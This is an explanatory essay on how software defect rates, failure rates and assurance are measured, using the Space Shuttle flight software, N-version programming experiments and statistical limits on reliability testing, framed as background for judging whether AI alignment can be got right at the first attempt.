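# Defect rates and costs of high-assurance software, and what they imply for getting AI alignment right the first time

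## What counts as a defect, a failure and assurance

Developers of high-assurance software must show with evidence that it will do what it should, usually because a failure could kill people. Examples are the flight software of the Space Shuttle, the controls of airliners, railway signalling, and seL4, a kernel (the core program of an operating system, which controls what every other program can access). A few of these programs come close to being free of bugs, but they cost far more to make than ordinary code. Some people who worry about advanced AI conclude that nobody will take comparable care with an AI system, so getting its alignment right at the first attempt is hopeless. Others see evidence that engineers can get very near perfection if they decide to pay for it. Both arguments rely on defect rates and costs, which are hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

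Alignment here means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The first critical try is the first time people run an AI capable of causing irreversible catastrophe in conditions that allow it to. The other terms come from software engineering.

### From a defect to a failure

A defect, also called a bug or a fault, is a flaw in a program. A failure is an event in which a running system does not do what it should. A defect can exist for decades without causing a failure, or it can cause many. An undiscovered defect in released software is called a latent defect.

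Suppose a controller fills a water tank. Once a second it reads a flow sensor and divides the volume still to fill by the flow to work out when to close the valve. The programmer didn't consider a flow of exactly zero, and on this processor dividing by zero stops the program. The program worked in tests at flows between 5 and 100 litres a minute, so the customer installed it. One night the water company shuts off the main, the sensor reads zero, and the program stops with the valve open. When the water comes back, nothing closes the valve and the tank overflows. The overflow is the failure. The defect is the line of code that divides by the flow without checking for zero, which was there from the day the programmer wrote it.

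*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that tried to settle the field's terms, adds a step between defect and failure. A fault (their word for the cause, which covers defects) stays dormant until some input activates it. It then produces an error, meaning a wrong internal state, which causes a failure only if it reaches the service that users receive. If a second routine in the controller notices that the program has stopped and restarts it with the last good reading, the tank fills normally. The defect is still there, but nobody outside sees anything. Anyone who suspects a zero reading can reproduce this problem in a minute, but Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the faults left in large, complex software are harder to catch, because they need a rare combination of internal state and outside requests.

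Defect density is the number of defects per thousand lines of code. If the controller has 2,000 lines and no other defect, its density is 0.5. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour (or per demand, or per run) under stated conditions of use, and defect density alone does not determine it. Suppose that in one plant the sensor gives an exact zero once in ten million readings. At 3,600 readings an hour, that makes 0.00036 failures per hour, or one in about 116 days. In a second plant, the staff shut the main every evening, so the sensor reads zero and the same program fails every day. The failure rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even though the code and its defect density are identical, because the plants have different operational profiles. An operational profile describes how often each kind of input or situation occurs in actual use.

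### Why two densities may not be comparable

A defect rate per thousand lines of code depends on which lines are counted. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, a web text last revised in 1999, reports that different counting rules can change the line count by up to a factor of five, even within one programming language. Some people include comments and blank lines. Coverity's *Open Source Report* (2008) leaves both out and counts a line with several statements as one line. The difference between total and changed lines can be even larger. Suppose a new release has 100,000 lines, of which the developers wrote or rewrote 5,000, and customers find ten defects in it. The vendor could honestly report either 0.1 defects per thousand total lines or 2 per thousand changed lines.

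The programming language also affects the number of defects per thousand lines. Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, gives a made-up example of an application that takes 2,000 lines in C and 1,000 in Java. The C version has 65 defects and the Java version 50, counting mistakes in requirements, design and documents as well as code. That is 32.5 defects per thousand lines for C and 50 for Java, so the version with more defects looks better. Jones prefers to divide by function points, which measure how much a program does for its user, and by that measure the Java version has the lower defect rate.

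The defect count in the numerator is no better defined. According to *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, some studies count only failures seen after release, others count every known fault, and others count whatever turned up after some arbitrary point in development. A second case from Jones, a project of about 50,000 Java statements, shows how much this matters. It starts with 3,773 defects from all stages of the work, over 70 per thousand lines. After reviews and testing, 115 remain at delivery, a little over 2 per thousand, and 22 of those are of high severity, roughly 0.4 per thousand. The figures come from a consultant's own model, not from measurement, so only the spread between them is worth remembering. People who work on safety often narrow the count further, to defects that could endanger someone.

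Defect counts also depend on how long and how hard anyone looked. A benchmarking group that Jones criticises counts user reports for 30 days after release, while IBM and others count for 90. He estimates that the shorter period catches only about a fifth of the defects that the longer one does. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* reports that several Hewlett-Packard systems with zero defects after release turned out never to have been used. It also describes a commercial system of 1.7 million lines in 28 parts. Users reported 481 distinct faults in a year, a low rate of 0.3 per thousand lines. But 80 of those faults were in the smallest part, which had only 4,000 lines and therefore 20 faults per thousand lines. A buyer who relied mostly on that part would have had a much worse impression of the product.

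### Reported densities for ordinary software

Coverity's defect rates for open-source code form a long series from a single supplier, but even this series is easy to misread. Coverity makes a static-analysis tool, which examines source code without running it and flags patterns that usually mean a bug, such as using a memory address that points nowhere. Coverity reported 0.25 defects per thousand lines for open-source projects in March 2008. Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity* gives 0.45 for 2011. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) gives 0.59 for C and C++ projects in 2013. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015), published after Synopsys had bought the tool, gives 0.61 across several languages.

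Open-source code almost certainly did not become more than twice as buggy in those six years. The 2008 and 2014 reports both say density was falling. The reported density rose because the tool changed. The 2008 figures come from an old version with twelve kinds of check, and the 2011 scan used a new engine that finds more defects in the same code. The set of projects also grew, from about 250 to 2,650. Coverity warned in 2008 that comparing its densities with those of other static-analysis tools was "a useless exercise", and the warning applies about as well to comparisons between versions of its own tool.

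In its 2014 press release, Synopsys also calls 1.0 defect per thousand lines the accepted industry standard for good software, but it is unclear who accepted it. Six years earlier, Coverity had given about 1 per thousand as the typical density in its experience scanning customers' code, so the standard may be little more than Coverity's old average.

The most often repeated defect figure for commercial software comes from *Code Complete*, a programming handbook by Steve McConnell. *Defects Density*, a set of lecture slides by yegor256, quotes the 2004 edition as giving 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code. *Bugs per lines of code* (2007), a software tester's blog post, quotes the book as giving 15 to 50, probably from an earlier edition. The post also repeats a 1992 claim that Microsoft's applications had 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines during in-house testing and 0.5 in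 the released product. McConnell attributed this to code reading combined with independent testing.

In Cleanroom development, programmers argue that each piece of code is correct before anyone runs it. Cleanroom projects of the 1980s and early 1990s, totalling over half a million lines of code, reported an average of 3.3 errors per thousand lines across all testing, counting from the first execution.

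| Software | Defects per 1,000 lines | Date | Count and denominator | Source and weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, USA and Europe | 5–10 | 1990s | Known defects after release; line rule not stated | *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*; rests on conference talks and unpublished figures |
| Commercial, "industry average" | 1–25 | 2004 | Errors in delivered code; period not stated | yegor256, quoting McConnell; another quotation of the book has 15–50 |
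| Commercial | 0.76 | 2014 | Findings of one tool; lines scanned | Synopsys; sells the tool, which sees only some kinds of defect |
| Open source | 0.25 | 2008 | Findings of one tool; no comments or blank lines | Coverity; same weakness, with an older version |
| Open source | 0.61 | 2014 | Findings of one tool; lines scanned | Synopsys; same weakness |
| Carefully built: Microsoft applications | 0.5 | 1992 | Defects in released product; period not stated | *Bugs per lines of code*; third-hand |
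| Carefully built: Cleanroom projects | 3.3 | 1980s to early 1990s | All errors found in testing, before release | The projects' own counts; no figure for defects left at delivery |

The rates in the second column count different things, so they can't be compared directly. The rate for Cleanroom code is thirteen times the rate for the open-source code of 2008, but the Cleanroom rate includes every error found in every test, while the open-source rate includes only the handful of patterns one tool could recognise. The table supports about an order-of-magnitude estimate at most. Ordinary commercial software probably reaches its users with between one and a few tens of defects per thousand lines, and a careful company can get below one. The Space Shuttle's flight software is the usual example of a program well below that.

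### Verification, validation and assurance

Suppose the maker of the tank controller hears about the overflow and writes a rule for the missing case. The specification, the statement of what the system must do, now reads: "If the flow is zero, no water is entering; leave the valve open and wait." The programmer adds a check, and the program follows the rule exactly, so it passes verification, which is checking that a program meets its specification.

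Then a mouse bites through the sensor cable. A dead sensor also reads zero, so the tank overflows again while the water is running. This time the code has no defect by the standard of its specification. The specification itself is wrong, because it doesn't account for a zero reading from a dead sensor. Validation is checking that the specification describes what people need in the world, and here it would have taken someone who knew the plant to ask what a zero reading can mean. Avižienis and colleagues define failure to include both cases, so a service fails either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. More testing against the written rule would not have found the cable problem, and neither would a formal proof, which is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification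 for every input the specification allows.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the evidence for it. It requires much more than having no known bugs, since a system may have none only because nobody has looked for them. The unused systems at Hewlett-Packard, for example, had no known bugs. Avižienis and colleagues give the older definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service that can "justifiably be trusted", and they stress the need for justification.

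For the controller, the property might be that the valve never stays open more than two seconds after the tank is full. The evidence might be a review of every division in the code and a series of tests with dead and faulty sensors. A safety case sets out the property and the evidence as a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use. The evidence holds only within an operating envelope, the range of conditions and inputs it covers, such as flows up to 100 litres a minute. If a customer connects the controller to a main that delivers 300 litres a minute, the assurance no longer applies, even though the code is unchanged and nobody has found a bug.

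Assurance also comes in degrees, and someone has to choose how much a system needs. Avižienis and colleagues give a second definition, in which a system is dependable if it avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so a dependable system may still fail occasionally. They count an unjustifiably high dependability requirement as a fault in the specification, because it raises development costs and can make the project fail. Their example is AAS, an American air-traffic-control system. A new contract in 1994 raised the complete outage allowed each year from three seconds to five minutes.

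## Defect density: the Space Shuttle flight software

The Space Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011, and its computers controlled almost everything it did in flight. Their main program throttled the engines, fired the steering jets and worked out the commands for landing. IBM wrote it for NASA, and other companies later took over the group that maintained it. Fishman's magazine article *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) called the program "bug-free" but also reported one error in each of its last three versions. People often quote the article's count of 17 errors in the last eleven versions as proof that near-perfect code is possible. An engineer who worked on the program has since published a longer and less flattering history, which includes several defects that could have killed a crew.

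### Four identical copies and a backup

The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that the flight program had about 420,000 lines of code, written in HAL, a language for systems that must respond within fixed times. The ground software had another 1.4 million lines, which engineers used to build the flight program, simulate missions and track versions. It had to be as good as the flight software, because a flawed simulator can hide defects and a flawed build tool can add them.

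During launch and landing, four computers ran identical copies of the program. *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988), a history written for NASA, describes how they stayed synchronized. Whenever a computer took an input, sent an output or moved to a new task, it sent a three-bit code to the others and waited up to four milliseconds for theirs. If one computer's code was late or wrong, the others stopped accepting its data and warned the crew, who then switched it off by hand. NASA left that last step to the crew so that a defect common to all the copies could not make the computers shut one another down.

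Running the same program on four computers protects against a broken computer, but not against a defect in the program, which all four would hit at the same moment. A fifth computer therefore ran a different, smaller program that the crew could switch to. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the backup could complete an ascent or an entry, keep control of the vehicle in orbit and do little else. As of 1996, no crew had needed it in flight.

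### How the group kept defects out

Programmers could not change a line of code without a specification. Fishman's example is a change that let the Shuttle navigate by GPS satellites. It affected 6,366 lines, or 1.5% of the program, and its specification ran to 2,500 pages. Programmers inspected new code closely in moderated meetings. A separate team of verifiers, with its own managers, then tested it by trying to make it fail in simulated flights.

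The two teams competed to find errors. Fishman reports that the group found 85% of its errors before formal testing began and 99.9% before delivery to NASA. A National Academies Press review, relying on IBM's own measures, gives about 80% before engineers built each version and 98% before its first release. NASA then spent six to nine months testing the delivered version with real flight hardware, while crews trained on it. According to SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*, a typical change near the end of the Shuttle program spent about nine months in the contractor's simulators and another six in a NASA laboratory.

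The group kept two large databases. One recorded when and why each line of code had changed. The other held every error anyone had made in almost 20 years, along with how it got in and which checks had missed it. The group used these records to predict how many errors a new version would contain. If programmers and testers found fewer than predicted, they kept working until the numbers matched.

After finding each defect, the group removed it, looked for its root cause, fixed the part of the process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar defects. One reason for so much attention to process, according to the National Research Council, is that testing alone would take longer than the software's lifetime to demonstrate very low failure rates.

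Fishman describes one case where the fourth step caught a serious defect. During crew training, the Shuttle's robot arm stopped moving whenever its wrist came close to a full turn. Because of a rounding error, the program calculated that the wrist had gone past 360 degrees, which its rules treated as impossible. Although this defect was not critical, the group looked for the same kind of calculation elsewhere and found eight. Seven were harmless, but the eighth pointed the main antenna and could have cut off contact with the ground at a critical time.

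### Defects that could have killed a crew

*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) gives a much fuller defect history. James Orr tested parts of the program before its first flight and was still working for its contractor in 2010.

Engineers recorded each suspected error in a discrepancy report. Before the first flight in April 1981, they judged that 2,764 of these reports described real errors in versions that IBM had already released to test laboratories, crew simulators and the launch site. *The Analysis of the Statistical and Historical Information Gathered During the Development* (Simmons, Marchbanks and Quick, 1982) counts 14,156 reports in total between June 1975 and December 1981, many of which led to no change in the software.

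Before the first flight, nobody systematically recorded how dangerous each error was. Orr therefore used a 1986 analysis of later reports, which found that about one in 50 errors in the ascent and entry software could have destroyed the vehicle and killed its crew. Applying that rate to the 2,764 errors gives a rough guess of 55 dangerous ones. Some of the 2,764 had nothing to do with ascent or entry, which would lower the figure, but Orr thinks dangerous errors were more common in the early versions, which would raise it.

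Test time was scarce in those years. The developers could run three tests on single computers at once, or one test on three computers together. Orr once had to check a procedure that took 18 hours in the test environment. He had three hours each weekend, so a single run took him six or seven weeks. The first launch attempt failed because a small software bug kept the backup from starting alongside the primary program (Garman, 1981, *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*).

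Seven potentially fatal defects got through all the checks. Six of them flew, four on the first mission. The seventh got as far as a launch attempt in June 1984, when a Shuttle started its engines and then aborted six seconds before liftoff. Orr estimates a one in six chance that, if it had lifted off, the program would have mistimed the commands for separating the solid rocket boosters. Engineers had noticed the timing problem but expected the hardware to cope with it. A hardware test in August, hours before the next planned launch, showed that it could not, and NASA delayed the flight by two days to fix the program.

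Most of the other six could occur only under unlikely conditions. One required a main engine to fail within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition, and Orr puts its probability at around 1 in 100,000. That defect was caused by a variable that started at 0 instead of 3.

Engineers found five of the seven potentially fatal defects between the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which software did not cause, and the next flight in September 1988. (Orr's slides misprint that year as 1998.) The contractors used the pause to audit the code for errors that resembled earlier ones. After flights resumed, nobody found another potentially fatal defect in software that had flown. The software had many less serious defects, though. Orr writes that when Challenger was lost, the program still contained over 300 errors that were discovered over the next 25 years.

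No crew encountered a potentially fatal defect in flight. Orr's separate tally lists 17 released code errors of the highest severity since 1981. Crews were never exposed to 11 of them, because engineers had fixed the error before flight or it was in dormant code. The National Academies Press review counts 16, eight of them in code that flew. It also counts 12 less severe errors that occurred during flights, three of which threatened the mission. Such errors became rare late in the program, and SLDinfo reports only three in 12 years.

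### The lock-up of September 1981

The crew of the second flight had extra time in the simulator because a fuel spill had loosened some of the Shuttle's tiles and delayed their launch. On 30 September they were practising an emergency in which all three main engines fail and the Shuttle heads for Rota in Spain. After the third engine failed, all four primary computers locked up, and a large X appeared on every display they controlled. After ten seconds the crew switched to the backup, which worked.

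Orr traces the defect to a routine that lets the steering jets draw fuel from the tanks of the larger manoeuvring engines. The routine needs several passes to finish, and it keeps a case number to select the block of code to run next. In the simulation, the second and third engines failed about a second apart. The routine started again before it had finished its first sequence, and nothing reset the case number. The number now matched none of the blocks, and the programmers had written no check for that, so the processor jumped into instructions from an unrelated part of the program.

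Those instructions eventually damaged the program status word, which tracks which instruction comes next and holds the processor's interrupt settings. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause its current task to handle something else. The damaged word indicated an arithmetic overflow and switched on an interrupt that is normally off. The operating system logged the interrupt and restored the status word, which still indicated an overflow, so the interrupt recurred immediately. This repeated every 345 microseconds, and no other task ran again.

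The defect was present on the first flight. Orr puts the chance of it causing a disaster on that flight at less than 1 in 240, because three engines would have had to fail, with the second and third failures between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds apart.

Afterwards the team audited every activity that takes more than one pass, asking what would happen if it restarted early, stopped halfway or received data that had changed in the meantime. But the audit missed a defect in the same part of the program. In March 1986, IBM engineers reviewing code for a computer upgrade found that the steering jets could fire with no fuel if a second main engine failed in the first 1.5 seconds of the fuel switch. According to Orr, someone had looked at the relevant variable in 1981 but explained the problem away because the requirements for the different emergencies were confusing. The defect had flown on about two dozen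 missions by the time the engineers found it. If it had been triggered, the backup program would not have saved the crew, because the jets would have had no fuel whichever program was running.

### Densities from the same program

If the program had 420,000 lines in January 1986, then 300 latent defects come to about 0.7 per thousand lines. The 420,000 figure dates from the 1990s, but it is probably close, because Simmons and colleagues counted 385,000 lines of application code in the release they studied. They also counted 100,000 lines of system code and 200,000 lines in files that other modules include. If all of those lines should be counted, the density drops to 0.44 per thousand. The figure of 300 defects can only be too low, because it leaves out any that nobody had found by the end of the program.

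Fishman's count of 17 errors probably covers only those that came in with each new version and were known by 1996, not every old defect still in the code. Dividing it by the total for eleven versions of 420,000 lines gives 0.004 errors per thousand lines, which would suggest much better software, but that total counts unchanged lines again in every version. If only changed lines count, and every version changed as many as the GPS update did, the 17 errors came from about 70,000 new or changed lines, or 0.24 per thousand.

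| Defects counted | Lines counted | Defects per 1,000 lines | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,764 errors found before the first flight | 420,000, the later size | 6.6 | Orr |
| Over 300 latent in January 1986 | 420,000 | 0.7 | Orr |
| The same 300 | 685,000, all source files in the release studied in 1982 | 0.44 | Orr; lines from Simmons and colleagues |
| 17 errors in eleven versions | 70,000 changed lines, if each version matched the GPS change | 0.24 | Fishman |
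| The same 17 | 4.6 million, every line of every version | 0.004 | Fishman |

The Shuttle program of 1986 had 0.7 defects per thousand lines, no better than the released code of a careful commercial company, but the comparison is unfair because a well-funded team searched for 25 years to find those 300 defects, and commercial counts often cover a far shorter period. Fishman says a commercial program of equivalent complexity would have 5,000 errors, about 12 per thousand lines, but he gives no source. The Shuttle's code was almost certainly much better than ordinary software, but the size of the difference depends on which row of the table is used, and the 0.004 figure that makes the code look nearly perfect is the least informative.

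### The estimated risk from software in ascent

A 2011 NASA analysis that Orr cites estimated the risk of the flight software causing a disaster during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 for STS-133, one of the last three. The first flight had ejection seats, and its figure is the chance that a software error causes a catastrophe and the seats then fail to save the crew. The STS-133 figure is the chance of the catastrophe alone. If the seats would have worked half the time, the chance of a catastrophe on the first flight was 1 in 300. So if the estimates are right, the software improved by more than the sevenfold difference between the two figures.

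These estimates are hard to check because they come from a risk model. At a constant risk of 1 in 600 per flight, 135 flights would pass without a software disaster about four times in five, so the Shuttle's record of no software disasters fits either figure. The estimated risk of losing the vehicle and crew from any cause also fell over the same period, from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90, and software made up about 2% of that risk at both dates.

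### What it cost

NASA first estimated that the software would cost $20 million. By Tomayko's account, it spent about $200 million, partly because NASA and its contractors changed the requirements over 2,000 times between 1975 and the first flight. For 420,000 lines, that is about $480 a line in the dollars of the time, assuming that the program had already reached its later size and that all the money went to the flight code. If the $200 million also paid for 1.4 million lines of ground software, the average falls to about $110. The records available to Simmons and colleagues don't show which figure is closer, because they contain only the hours IBM billed to NASA, in categories that changed twice. They do show that spending on development and verification continued at much the same rate after the first flight.

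In 1996 the group had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, according to Fishman. That is $83 per year for each existing line of code. The cost per new or changed line was far higher, about $1,800 if a year's work came to three changes the size of the GPS update, which is only a guess. If the 1996 budget was typical of all 30 years of flight, the total with development was about $1.25 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of the 420,000 lines. That total mixes dollars from different decades, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

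Fishman thought money was not the critical constraint, since $35 million was a tiny part of NASA's budget, but most software has no customer with a budget that large. Even *Space Shuttle Software Development and Certification*, a presentation on the project's own methods, raises the question of how later projects could achieve similar success cost-effectively.

### Process, age and small changes

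Fishman credits the process, and good evidence supports him. He reports that the group cut its error rate by 90% in the ten years before his article. Reviews, audits and simulations found the most dangerous defects before any flight exposed them, and engineers found seven of the 17 most severe errors without running the program. Errors also stayed low when morale and workforce stability were at their worst. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, dates that period to 1993 to 1998, and Fishman's article, which reports one error per version, appeared in the middle of it.

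But other things changed as well. By 1991 the Shuttles had new computers, and the testers could run up to six three-computer tests at once instead of one. Flights stopped for over two and a half years after Challenger, which gave everyone time to look for old mistakes. The software also got older, and each old defect that someone removed stayed out as long as nobody rewrote the code around it. Orr lists removing defects left by earlier, flawed work as a goal separate from improving the process.

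Most changes to the Shuttle flight software were small. When the group had to test a large new piece of software, United Space Alliance (2001), by then the contractor, wrote that its verification methods had specialised over time and were extremely effective for "relatively small changes". It wanted guidance on using them for a large one. Small changes could also introduce errors. In 1982 programmers replaced a fixed limit of 0.05 g with an adjustable value, but the value supplied was 1.61, the same acceleration in feet per second squared instead of g. The team inspected the change but released it without testing. A crew in the simulator later ran into the error, which in one kind of emergency would have left the steering jets without fuel.

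One program isn't enough evidence to separate these causes cleanly. The process probably explains why each change introduced so few defects, but the scarcity of old defects by the 1990s owes at least as much to 15 years of use, audits and repairs. A new project could adopt the mature process from its first day, but it would not have those 15 years behind it. It might well still do better than the Shuttle did in 1981, when it flew with four potentially fatal defects that nobody knew about.

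## From defect counts to the probability of failure

In January 1986 the Shuttle's flight software still had over 300 undiscovered defects, yet no software failure ever killed a crew. Most of those defects could cause a failure only in rare circumstances. The harm a defect does depends on how often real use triggers it, which varies enormously between defects.

### Adams's rare defects

Edward Adams measured this variation in a 1984 study of IBM's software products by estimating how often each defect would cause trouble if nobody fixed it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites his finding that about a third of the defects would each show up only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fairly small number of frequent defects caused most of the trouble, and customers tended to find those early.

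Suppose one program has 1,000 defects that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years, and another has a single defect that causes a failure every day. The first program fails about once in five years, while the second fails over 1,800 times in the same period.

Real programs show the same thing on a smaller scale. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students write the same program and ran each version on a million simulated inputs. Three of the versions had three defects each, and they failed 97, 1,149 and 9,656 times. The version with the most defects had seven and failed 883 times.

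Adams's figure of 5,000 years reflects the operational profile of IBM's customers as a group. A customer whose nightly accounts included the combination that triggers the same defect would encounter it every night.

Because frequent defects show up first, each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that had run for 6,380 units of time by its 40th failure in testing, when its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure it had run for 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as long, but the estimated mean time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054. Repairs can also add defects. Citing Adams again, Littlewood and Strigini report that some large systems eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce the program's reliability as to improve it.

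The usual target for airliner systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A defect that appears once in 5,000 years, which is not worth worrying about in most software, appears about once every 44 million hours. If it could bring down an aircraft, that defect alone would exceed the limit by a factor of 23.

### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is (1 − p)^(Kt). For small p, this is almost exactly e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

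Now suppose that testers run the program for t hours and see no failure. If the true rate were some limit λ₀ or worse, the chance of such a clean run would be at most e^(−λ₀t). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ₀, the testers need that chance to be 5% or less:

e^(−λ₀t) ≤ 0.05

λ₀t ≥ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

t ≥ 3.0 / λ₀

If λ₀ is one per billion hours, t comes to three billion hours.

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy on test | With 1,000 copies on test |
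|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

One failure during the test run raises the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the programmers fix the defect, they have a new program, and the fix may have introduced a worse defect. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs match the operational profile and that someone notices every wrong answer.

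In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA used the same model to calculate how long testers would wait for a first failure. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

They also asked whether testers could save time by fixing defects as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. They used data on six programs from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan (1982), described in *Software Reliability*. In one program, the chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and the 23rd defect alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For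 the other five programs, the last defect would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond anything observed.

Systems that rarely receive inputs are quicker to test. If a system gets one input a day and testers can run each one in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time drops to 1.3 years. This speedup doesn't help with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second.

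Littlewood and Strigini modeled the beliefs of an observer who, before the test, finds every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore support only an even chance of another thousand, and about a one in a thousand chance of another million. The observer would need three billion failure-free hours to be 95% sure that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, as in the calculation above.

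Littlewood and Strigini admit that such an ignorant observer is unrealistic, since engineers know a good deal about a program before they test it. Most attempts to get past the limit use that knowledge or combine several programs that each have to meet only a modest target.

### Several versions of the same program

In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system would fail about once per 100 million hours. Testers could then test each version to a feasible level and calculate the system's failure rate from the results. But Butler and Finelli point out that if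 the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of a system failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. The 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

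Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.0007 per input. But more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently (calculated from the published test statistic). On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

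Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Shared failures involved versions from both universities.

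Versions can fail together even when their programmers share no particular misconception. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, every version has a 1% chance of failing on a hard input, and none ever fails on an easy one. Each version then fails once in 10,000 inputs. If the versions failed independently, two of them would fail together once in 100 million inputs, but they actually do so once in a million, because both fail only on the hard ones. Littlewood and Strigini give this uneven difficulty as a reason to expect shared failures even from teams that worked separately.

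Algirdas Avižienis, a leading proponent of the method who also co-wrote the taxonomy of faults and failures, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They objected that the student programmers had followed no strict development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, with six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

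In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the Los Angeles group had run the statistical test. That group's 64-page specification had also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's short specification did. A NASA team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, then ran an experiment with 20 versions from four universities and also rejected independence.

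Knight and Leveson have the better evidence on independence, although their reply is a polemic and quotes the critics selectively. It is less clear whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures, because nobody had run a controlled comparison.

Voting did help in Knight and Leveson's data, where groups of three versions failed on about 0.00004 of inputs, about 17 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. A 17-fold improvement is useful, but it is far too small to close the gap between the failure rates testers can measure and one failure per billion hours.

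A future experiment that found no shared failures would not show that the versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An experimenter who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low.

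Cost used to limit the method as well, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. Lower cost doesn't make the versions less likely to share mistakes, and versions from a single model could plausibly share more of them than versions from 27 students.

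### Confidence from the process or a proof

A developer's good record gives only limited reason to trust its next program before testing. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next program misses its target. Even the ten successes would be hard to establish, because success here means that a program achieved the very low failure rate, which nobody can measure.

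They also calculated how confident an observer must be before a test to reach a given level of confidence after it. In their example, an observer who wants to believe, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has a 50% chance of surviving a million more must already have given it a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test began. The test adds only about four percentage points.

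Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to use prior confidence. Nobody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so the assessor commits to one statement about these probabilities and then assumes the least favourable set consistent with it.

Suppose an assessor studies the development records and a formal proof, and concludes that there is a 90% chance that the program has no defect that could cause a catastrophe. The other 10% could lie at any failure rate. If the claim is a rate of at most one per billion hours, the worst place for that 10% is just above the limit, because such a program misses the target but hardly ever fails in a test. After t clean hours, the probability that the program meets the target is at least

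0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−t/1,000,000,000))

This reaches 95% when t is about 750 million hours. That is a quarter of the three billion hours needed without the prior confidence, but one copy would still have to run for about 85,000 years. A million hours without a failure would raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 90.01%.

The method does more for less extreme claims. After the same million hours, the assessor can put the chance of a catastrophe in the next hour at no more than about 4 in 100 million, even if the 10% is placed in the way least favourable to this claim. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would put it at one in a million. The assessor's bound is about 25 times lower, which is a real improvement provided the 90% was justified.

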